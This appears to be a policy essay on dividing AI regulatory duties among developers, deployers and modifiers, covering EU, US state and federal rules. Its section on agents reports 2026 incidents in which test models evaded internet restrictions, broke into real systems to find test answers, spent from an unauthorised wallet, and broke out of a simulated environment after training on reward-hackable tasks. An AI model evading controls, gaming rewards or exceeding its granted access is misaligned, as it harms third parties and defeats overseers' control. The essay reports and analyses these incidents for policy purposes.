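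Many parties modify existing AI models. The model-sharing website Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them altered versions of others. Williams and colleagues nevertheless found few verified cases in which a modification caused harm, partly because this is hard to prove.

### Europe's separate rules for models and uses

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes how the EU's 2024 AI Act sets one group of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it built and tested the model, and must give companies that build on the model the information they need. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model could pose a systemic risk, and the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. Developers that release their models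 openly have lighter documentation duties because, according to Teichmann, they have given up control over what happens to the models afterward.

The EU's rules for AI models have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to fine model developers since August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026.

The second set of duties depends on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, classifies software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or marks exams as high-risk. The developer must manage the system's risks, document it and show that it meets the requirements. The deployer must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it proves dangerous.

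These rules were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies to write technical standards that companies could follow, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The EU therefore postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots, to 2 August 2028. By October 2026 the bodies had published one standard, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the EU's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they merely bought time.

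Carmakers could meet the immobiliser deadline because the device was already on sale. The AI Act set a deadline for its rules on high-risk uses before anyone had written the standards, and legislators later postponed it. Most of those rules will not apply until December 2027, but the EU will enforce its rules on model developers before then.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a deployer takes on the builder's duties if it puts its own brand on a system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. The boundary is harder to draw for the underlying model, but European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that a modifier becomes the developer of a new model when its changes use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Further training can strip out a model's safeguards with far less computation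 than that, so someone who does this would usually not count as the model's developer.

The Act also bans nine practices. Eight of the bans, including one on scoring people by their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This ban is the closest the Act comes to a removal, because it takes a kind of product off the market.

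### California and New York: duties on large developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Training computation determines which companies the law covers, but most of the duties concern how those companies behave.

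New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. AI Law Tracker, a website that follows state legislation, lists the act's effective date as 1 January 2027.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Both laws define an audit as an assessment needed to comply with state law, so they regulate the auditors and leave other statutes to decide who needs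 an audit. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado regulates the use of AI. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026 and which replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. From 1 January 2027, the new law applies to software that materially influences decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits.

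Suppose a bank uses such software to reject a loan application. The bank must tell the applicant beforehand that it uses the software, and within 30 days of the rejection it must explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but the bank has to offer this human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The software's developer must give the bank a description of the training data, the known limitations, and instructions for use and human review.

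The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* bases a developer's duties on the purpose for which it sold the software. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or configures it for decisions such as lending or hiring and its terms of use forbid that use. Whether the law covers a model developer therefore depends largely on how it markets the model and what it writes in its terms. A company that adapts exempt software for such decisions becomes a developer, and the original developer no longer has these duties if an unrelated company changed the software's intended use.

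Colorado also divides liability between developers and deployers. When a decision breaks anti-discrimination law, each is liable for its own share of the fault, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Neither can use a contract to pass on liability that arises solely from its own actions, so a large developer can't require its customers to cover that liability.

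It is uncertain when enforcement will start. xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended. The attorney general's office is still writing rules under the new law and held a hearing on them on 26 October. It says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replies in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least a year between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect.

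California's rules on automated decisions, under its privacy law, take effect on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California covers only software that replaces human judgement, while Colorado also covers software that assists it. Unlike Colorado, California exempts many smaller businesses. But California gives people more protection, because a business must usually let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

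### A voluntary federal framework and two withdrawn models

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Anthropic's two newest models. The government cited national security and cybersecurity and required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone and restored them on 1 July. In the terms used for older industries, the government ordered a gate, but the supplier could not operate it and instead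 removed the product for nearly three weeks.

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's voluntary review of AI models amounts to licensing in practice. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products overnight has a strong reason to accept a voluntary review. But a statutory licence would normally come with published criteria and a way to appeal. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

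The table shows the status of each rule as of 5 December 2026. A rule binds the artifact if it applies to a model because of the model's own properties. It binds the company if it governs how an organisation behaves, and it binds the use if it depends on what someone does with the AI.

| Rule | Status | Who carries the duty | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Model developers | Artifact |
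| EU rules on high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Builders and deployers of the systems | Use |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of the largest models | Company |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with an auditor register due by January 2029 | Auditors | Company |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | Large developers | Company |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Begins 1 January 2027, enforcement uncertain | Deployers, and developers who sell for these decisions | Use |
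| California automated-decision rules | Begin 1 January 2027 | Businesses making the decisions | Use |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Nobody | Artifact, if the developer agrees |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Access restored 1 July 2026 | Anthropic | Artifact |

### The case for regulating use

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, wants governments to regulate what people do with AI, not its development. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that the law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer, but has no special rules for making hammers. American legislators likewise held people responsible for what they did with the internet's technical protocols and did not regulate the protocols themselves.

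Perault's best argument is probably the one about competition. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with complicated rules and a start-up cannot, so regulating development could leave consumers with fewer models to choose from. He adds that most harmful conduct is already illegal whether or not it involves AI, and that prosecutors may need training and money more than new laws.

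The hammer comparison works best for harms that a court can punish afterwards. It works less well if the harm is irreversible or the police can't reach the person responsible. Governments have also regulated how some products are made, and the Dutch immobiliser results show that this can work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulating use can burden AI development as much as direct regulation does, because businesses facing compliance costs will buy less AI.

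A deployer can also be held responsible only for what it can examine. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) proposed that developers selling models for high-risk purposes should have to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its training. The buyer could then test it thoroughly and carry all the legal duties. Engler conceded that his plan would do nothing about deepfakes and other malicious uses, and might make the problem slightly worse by spreading the models further.

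### The case for regulating models

Supporters of regulating models reply that a few developers can comply with rules more easily than thousands of customers, who can then use AI freely. Developers also decide what a model learns and which requests it refuses. Williams and colleagues call developers a sensible starting point for regulation because they generally have the money and skill to reduce risks.

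A law regulating AI models needs a test for which models it covers. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it relied on model size without adequately considering whether the models were used in high-risk settings.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to the size test because they doubt that training computation will remain a good guide to danger, however often a regulator updates the threshold. In September 2024, shortly before the veto, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which performs better when it has more time to work on a question, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Computation is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether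 to include a failed training run or the computation that another model used to generate training data. States could decide differently, and developers could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

### The case for regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems, which they put at five to ten in the United States. The law would cover a company if, for example, its annual spending on AI research passed a certain amount. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers at the company level, because their products change too quickly for product-by-product rules.

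Entity-based regulation covers risks that no single model presents, such as a developer guarding its research secrets badly or an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Regulators could also follow a company's work before a dangerous model exists, which matters to Ball and Ramakrishnan because they think the main task for now is to find out how serious the risks are. They don't claim that this approach should replace all other rules, and their proposal excludes specialised systems, such as software that processes insurance claims.

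SB 53 partly follows this approach. It limits its framework duty to companies with high revenue, but it keeps a test based on training computation. A spending test is also imperfect, because a small company can alter a powerful open-weight model for a tiny fraction of the original cost, which would fall below any reasonable threshold.

### Duties on modifiers

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to close that gap:

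- Regulators could put duties on modifiers directly, such as testing an altered model for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents.
- They could require the original developer to prevent risky changes, for example by limiting what customers may alter.
- They could rely on existing liability law and publish voluntary guidance.

Imposing legal duties on anyone who modifies a model would cover the company that made the change, but also thousands of individuals and small firms, some of whom lack the access or information to find the risks they have created. Placing the duty on the original developer keeps the law simple, but the developer cannot foresee every modification and may forbid useful ones to protect itself. Issuing guidance instead costs the least, but it may also achieve the least.

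Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and including protection against risky modifications in any rules for developers. They would add duties on modifiers only if a change has raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely to, and if regulating the modifier as well as the developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. These conditions would exempt most modifiers, but people who remove safeguards on purpose would remain a problem because they are the least likely to test the result and report it.

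### How a weak downstream rule can lower safety

These positions all concern which company should carry a duty. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask how the other companies would react. They use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to model a regulator, a developer and a downstream firm that adapts the developer's AI model.

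The regulator moves first and may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer builds the model to a safety level x, and the downstream firm raises it to a final level y. Customers pay more for safer products, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest case, with revenue equal to y and split evenly, the profits are:

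developer: 0.5 × y − x²

downstream firm: 0.5 × y − (y − x)²

With no regulation, the downstream firm adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than it earns. The developer knows this and stops at 0.25 for the same reason. The product ends up with a safety of 0.50, and each company makes

0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875

Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety of at least 0.49 and puts the duty on the downstream firm alone. The rule looks harmless, since the product already exceeds it. But the developer can now do nothing and leave all the work to the downstream firm, which still makes a tiny profit by complying:

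0.5 × 0.49 − 0.49² = 0.0049

The developer earns 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245 at no cost, more than before. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

Safety can fall further. If the two companies split revenue evenly, the developer gains from doing nothing whenever half the required level exceeds 0.1875, so whenever the minimum is above 0.375. Every minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, and the worst cuts it by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one of 0.50 or more cannot reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful range exists for any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

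They also show that duties on both companies can help everyone. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 in the final product, the results are:

| Rule | Developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49 on the downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
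| Minimum of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the final product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The companies couldn't reach the last row by a simple promise, because once the developer had done its part, the downstream firm would earn more by adding only 0.25. The regulation lets each company rely on the other.

Laufer and colleagues then let the companies invest in performance as well as safety and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer. Safety again fell when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the downstream firm.

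### The assumptions behind the result

The model treats safety as a single quantity, so a unit of safety from the downstream firm fully replaces one from the developer. But as Laufer's article notes, a company adapting an AI model for doctors' notes cannot easily find the weaknesses it inherited. If the company can't make up for the developer's neglect, a weak rule could do more harm than the model predicts. However, a downstream firm that cannot meet the minimum alone would leave the market, which gives the developer a reason to keep investing in safety.

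There is also only one developer. If there were several, a downstream firm could choose one that had done more of the safety work, so competition might prevent some of the neglect. Developers may also have other reasons to invest in safety, such as their reputation or fear of lawsuits.

The downstream firm in the model can only add safety, so the model doesn't describe the modifiers Williams and colleagues worry about, who remove safety by accident or on purpose. The model also assumes that penalties are strict enough for every regulated company to comply.

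The "weak" rules in the result are those that require no more safety than companies would provide anyway. Regulators may not know what that level is, so they could set a harmful minimum by mistake. But the model is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a real market. Colorado's law won't provide a good test, because it requires notices and an opportunity for human review but sets no minimum level of safety.

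## Which AI duties suit developers and which suit deployers

Laufer and colleagues used a game to show that a duty on the wrong company can lower safety. Legal scholars have a test for choosing the right one, which comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the accidents they would prevent.

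Suppose a model that summarises medical notes sometimes leaves out a patient's allergies. Suppose also that the developer could correct the fault once for $1 million, while 500 hospitals would each spend $10,000 checking summaries, or $5 million in total. The developer is then the cheapest cost avoider. But if the fault appears only with abbreviations that one hospital uses, the developer may never come across it, and that hospital should do the checking.

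The test works only if somebody knows how to prevent the harm. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, makes this point about strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Strict liability encourages a company that knows how to prevent a harm to do so. If AI developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability only penalises them for releasing the model. Choi prefers negligence law, under which developers are liable only if they took too little care.

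### Weighing misuse against use

The formula for harm prevented leaves out the cost to lawful users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, made an early attempt to include it for AI. Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders some good uses, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. For a filter that either answers a request or refuses it, their formula comes down to:

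good done ÷ harm done = (misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (share of misuses refused ÷ share of uses refused)

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that it does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. A filter refuses 80 per cent of the harmful requests and 2 per cent of the ordinary ones:

0.001 × 50 × (0.80 ÷ 0.02) = 2

The filter does twice as much good as harm. If it refused 5 per cent of ordinary requests, it would do only 0.8 times as much good as harm, and people would be better off without it.

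Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to limit the damage or punish the offender, because a developer often lacks the context to judge a request. A question about breaking into a network may come from a criminal or from someone hired to test its security. They would restrict the model itself when later measures are too weak, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction hardly affects lawful users. Their test and Calabresi's, together with the conditions from the older industries, divide the duties differently for five harms:

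| Harm | Who can recognise it | Close substitute? | Cost of refusals | Where the main duty fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Developer | Increasingly, in open-weight models | Low if refusals are narrow | Developer |
| Fraud and phishing | Banks, email services, platforms | Yes | High | Whoever carries the message or the money |
| Sexual images of real people | Developer, deployer and platform, but none sees consent | Yes, open-weight image models | Low | Developer and deployer |
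| Biased hiring or lending | Deployer | Irrelevant, since the duty follows the decision | High | Deployer |
| Unintended acts by agents | Developer and deployer, each in part | Irrelevant, since nobody wants the harm | Moderate | Developer and deployer |

### Biological weapons

Punishment comes too late to stop an epidemic, so the duty has to fall on someone who can act earlier. The developer is well placed to do this because the most dangerous requests concern a small field that few people have an innocent reason to ask about. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude 4 You*, Anthropic said these safeguards should cause refusals only on "a very narrow set of topics".

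A deployer knows less about weapons than the developer does, but more about its own staff. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that the public should not get, and it can check who is asking. The developer can therefore block such requests by default and lift the block for approved laboratories, on condition that they control access. Anderljung and Hazell suggest a similar approval process for researchers who work on countermeasures to toxins.

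Rules aimed at the largest models would still miss some dangerous tools. In 2021 two researchers adapted a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules. Within hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it generated more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. No computation threshold would cover a program that small. Partly for this reason, Anderljung and Hazell think controls on physical materials, such as checks by companies that make chemicals to order, probably matter more than controls on AI. Screening by DNA suppliers is a control of the same kind.

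### Fraud and phishing

Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or money, and they are hard to recognise because they resemble ordinary business emails. A developer that refused every request to write a persuasive message from a bank would turn away many honest marketers and bank employees.

Detecting AI-written text doesn't solve the problem either. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI detector that caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written text. Even a perfect detector would flag the work of many honest people who write with AI.

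Scammers also don't need the best model. In 2018 researchers built a simple program that sent phishing tweets tailored to each target. In a small experiment, people clicked on its links about as often as on links in tweets written by a person, and the program worked much faster. If a 2018 program could do that, a scammer turned away by one developer can easily find another model that is good enough.

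Banks and email services have better information, since they see who receives a message and where the money goes. They also have a good record. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it. American law limits a cardholder's fraud losses to $50 in most cases, so the card company bears the rest and has a reason to prevent fraud. This is close to how Calabresi's test would assign liability.

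These companies are often neither the developer nor the deployer of the model that wrote the message, so a debate about dividing duties between those two can miss the best candidate. A developer that hosts its model can still look for accounts that repeatedly produce scam-like messages, and investigate or restrict them, because a thousand similar messages sent to strangers are much stronger evidence of a scam than a single message.

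### Sexual images of real people

Software can recognise a sexual image and sometimes a face, but it can't determine whether the person shown consented. This limit matters less because lawful users lose very little if the software refuses all sexual images of identifiable people. A developer can also make a model worse at producing such images by removing sexual images from its training data, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL-E 2 and Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

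The deployer knows things that the developer doesn't. A company that runs a photo-editing app knows that its users upload pictures of real people, and can block requests to undress them even if the underlying model allows it. An app built to undress people in photos has no lawful use worth protecting, so removal is the right control. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, and the EU's new ban covers such systems.

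Open-weight models are a close substitute for models whose developers control access. Williams and colleagues report that modified versions of image models such as Stable Diffusion have made deepfakes more realistic. The original developer can't withdraw those versions, so regulators are left with the people who modify and share them. A 2025 British bill proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to create sexual images of children, which would apply to people who modify models as well as to large companies.

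Platforms where people share images can act against illegal images no matter which model made them. Many already compare uploads with known illegal images and remove matches. Developers could help platforms by adding invisible watermarks to the images their models generate. Researchers have also shown how to give each copy of a model its own fingerprint, so that investigators could trace an image to the person who received that copy. The fingerprint would help little if the developer let people download the model anonymously.

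### Biased decisions in hiring and lending

Bias in lending is usually visible only across many decisions. Suppose a bank's software rejects 30 per cent of applicants from one neighbourhood and 20 per cent of equally creditworthy applicants from another. No single rejection would look wrong. The software's developer would see individual requests at most, while the bank has every application and knows which borrowers later repaid.

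Displacement hardly matters when a bank uses AI to make lending decisions. A scammer refused by one model can switch to another, but a bank that replaces its software with a rival product or a loan officer still makes the same kinds of decisions under the same law. Penalties also work better against a bank than against a scammer, because a bank has an address, assets and a licence it wants to keep.

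A block in the model would seriously harm lawful users. A general chatbot that refused to discuss job applicants couldn't help people write references, prepare for interviews or check an advertisement for unfair wording. Colorado's approach of putting most duties on the deployer therefore fits the harm.

The developer still has a smaller duty. If 200 banks use the same model and it rates people with certain names lower, one test by the developer costs less than 200 tests by the banks. A developer that sells a model for such decisions should test it and share the results with buyers. The bank still has to check its own decisions, since a model that treats the developer's test cases fairly may treat the bank's customers unfairly.

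### Agents that do what nobody asked

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. It can cause harm that neither its user nor its developer intended. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, largely to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

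Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told the model it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond that test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

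Other incidents were smaller. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one OpenAI model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it, and that OpenAI found out more than two months later. Another downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide it knew nothing about.

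Most of these incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, often with the usual safeguards off, so they aren't evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave. But they show that the harm has two sources, which different parties control.

Whoever runs the agent decides what it can access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run hacking tests in isolation from the internet by default, to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and to monitor the agent so that they can stop it. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a task can't be solved. OpenAI's experience supports this advice. Its test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that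 the agents discussed with one another.

Only the developer can change how the model behaves when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 sets of tasks that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The company was studying its own products in simulations, but the comparison is a fairly direct test of whether the training caused the behaviour. In spring 2026 Anthropic had found faults in more than 10 per cent of the training tasks it was using, which no hospital or bank could have discovered.

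Agent incidents resemble car accidents more than thefts because the user doesn't want to defeat the safeguard, so Haddon's passive protection should work well against them. But unlike airbags, some agents looked for ways around their own restrictions. Displacement can therefore come from the tool itself, even when everyone involved wants the control to work.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, divides the work similarly. OpenAI reviews customers' agents and can stop a conversation, but it warns that its monitoring can miss problems and tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Human approval is active protection, and the record of seat belts suggests many people won't keep it up. Limits on what an agent can access protect people even when nobody is reviewing its actions.

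### Finding and reporting agent incidents

The developer can usually find these incidents with the least effort because it holds the records. Anthropic could run searches that a customer or a victim could not. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cases. It later searched about 481 million and found all four, and no others as serious.

However, a developer that can monitor its agents may still fail to do so. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the alert that exposed the July break-in came on 19 July. Outside researchers later found attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, including some on Australian government sites (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue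 AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*).

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events, and that voluntary disclosure has limits. OpenAI has said that the field lacks a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A duty to report would fit the developer, and it would have to cover training and testing as well as products on sale.

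### Hosted models and released files

A developer that hosts its model can refuse requests, check customers' identities, keep records and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model after release. A government order in June 2026 made Anthropic deactivate Claude Fable 5 three days after launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Nobody could have recalled the model if thousands of people had already downloaded it.

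UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that safeguards were improving but varied between companies, and that testers could get past them in some way in every system they tried. But when the provider of a hosted model finds a weakness, it can repair the model for all its users at once, whereas Hyundai and Kia had to rely on owners to get their cars updated.

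Most of a developer's influence over an open-weight model ends at release, and what remains comes from what it did during training. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models for protein research worked well and left other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo it. The developer's duties therefore have to apply before release, when it can still test the model, filter its data or decide not to publish it.

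Once a model's files are released, more of the duty has to move to the deployer. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no provider watching for misuse, so it has to keep the records and monitor the agents itself. Williams and colleagues point out that someone with the model's files may also be better able to find and reduce the risks of a modification than someone who reaches the model over the internet.

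### How much time a restriction buys

Open-weight models also limit what rules on hosted models can achieve, because a user refused by a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one. UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

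The formula shows what a shorter gap costs. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 small companies' computers a year, and half of the break-ins depend on a new AI ability. At first only hosted models have it, and 90 per cent of them carry a block that works eight times in ten. A tenth of the prevented break-ins return by other means:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.324

The block prevents 324 break-ins a year. Then an open-weight model gains the same ability. Some criminals use it from the start, so coverage falls to 60 per cent. Many others switch to it when a hosted model refuses them, so displacement rises to 70 per cent:

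0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.072

Now the same block, working exactly as well as before, prevents only 72 a year. All these numbers are invented, but the midpoints of UK AISI's two ranges, 5.5 and 8 months, show how the gap affects the first year's total:

| Gap before an open model catches up | Break-ins prevented in the first year |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 240 |
| 5.5 months | 188 |
| No gap | 72 |

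The real decline would be more gradual, because some criminals lack the skill or the computers to run an open model. The gap may differ for other abilities, since UK AISI measured it only for hacking. UK AISI has also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, limiting access to the original tool will delay misuse for less time.

A rule that restricts hosted models only postpones the harm unless software companies prepare during the delay. They could use the hosted model to find and repair weaknesses in their products before criminals have an equivalent. A few months of these repairs, combined with the rule, could permanently prevent much of the harm.

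### Where the older cases mislead

Unlike an immobiliser, a model has thousands of uses. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, argues that the abilities that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to criminals, so nobody can remove one without the other. Product rules address each harm separately, without counting benefits elsewhere. He would rather regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and access to computing power. His objection is strong for phishing, where the harmful skill is ordinary writing, but weaker for biological weapons and sexual images, where narrow refusals have little effect on lawful users.

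He also doubts that rules on single products can deal with harm that builds up gradually. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no single phone or app did it. The older cases offer little help here because each involved something that could be counted, such as stolen cars, deaths or home laboratories. The effect of AI companions on people's relationships may never show up in such a count.

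Another difference is that a model file never wears out and costs almost nothing to copy, whereas farmers eventually use up a banned pesticide and old cars end up as scrap. Removal, which had the most consistent record for pesticides, is therefore barely possible once a model is public. People may move to newer models, but the old one can still do everything it could at release.

Models also change after sale. Choi warns that product liability works best for goods that are final when they leave the factory, and that applying it to AI could encourage developers to release models and then disclaim responsibility for what others make of them. A developer has a better excuse if someone else's retraining made the model behave very differently. This is a reason to keep some duties on those who modify models, even though most of them are small.

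Finally, unlike a car, an AI agent can take harmful actions that nobody told it to take. Leicht thinks that the more independently an agent acts, the less sense it makes to hold its user or developer responsible, and that liability for acts nobody could predict might stop companies from deploying agents at all. Choi argues that the model's own behaviour doesn't excuse its developer, which is responsible for releasing an unpredictable system without proper controls. On this view, to be liable, the developer has to foresee only the general nature of the harm, not exactly how it will happen.

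Choi's argument has become stronger since he made it in 2024. After the disclosures of 2026, no developer can plausibly claim that it couldn't foresee that an agent with a hard task and an internet connection might break into somebody's computer. Leicht is right that foreseeing a harm doesn't mean knowing how to prevent it. But Calabresi's test still applies when nobody can make the agent reliable, because whoever controls the agent's access can always restrict it further. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI, an evaluation partner or a government testing institute controlled that access, and for most agents now in use the deployer does.
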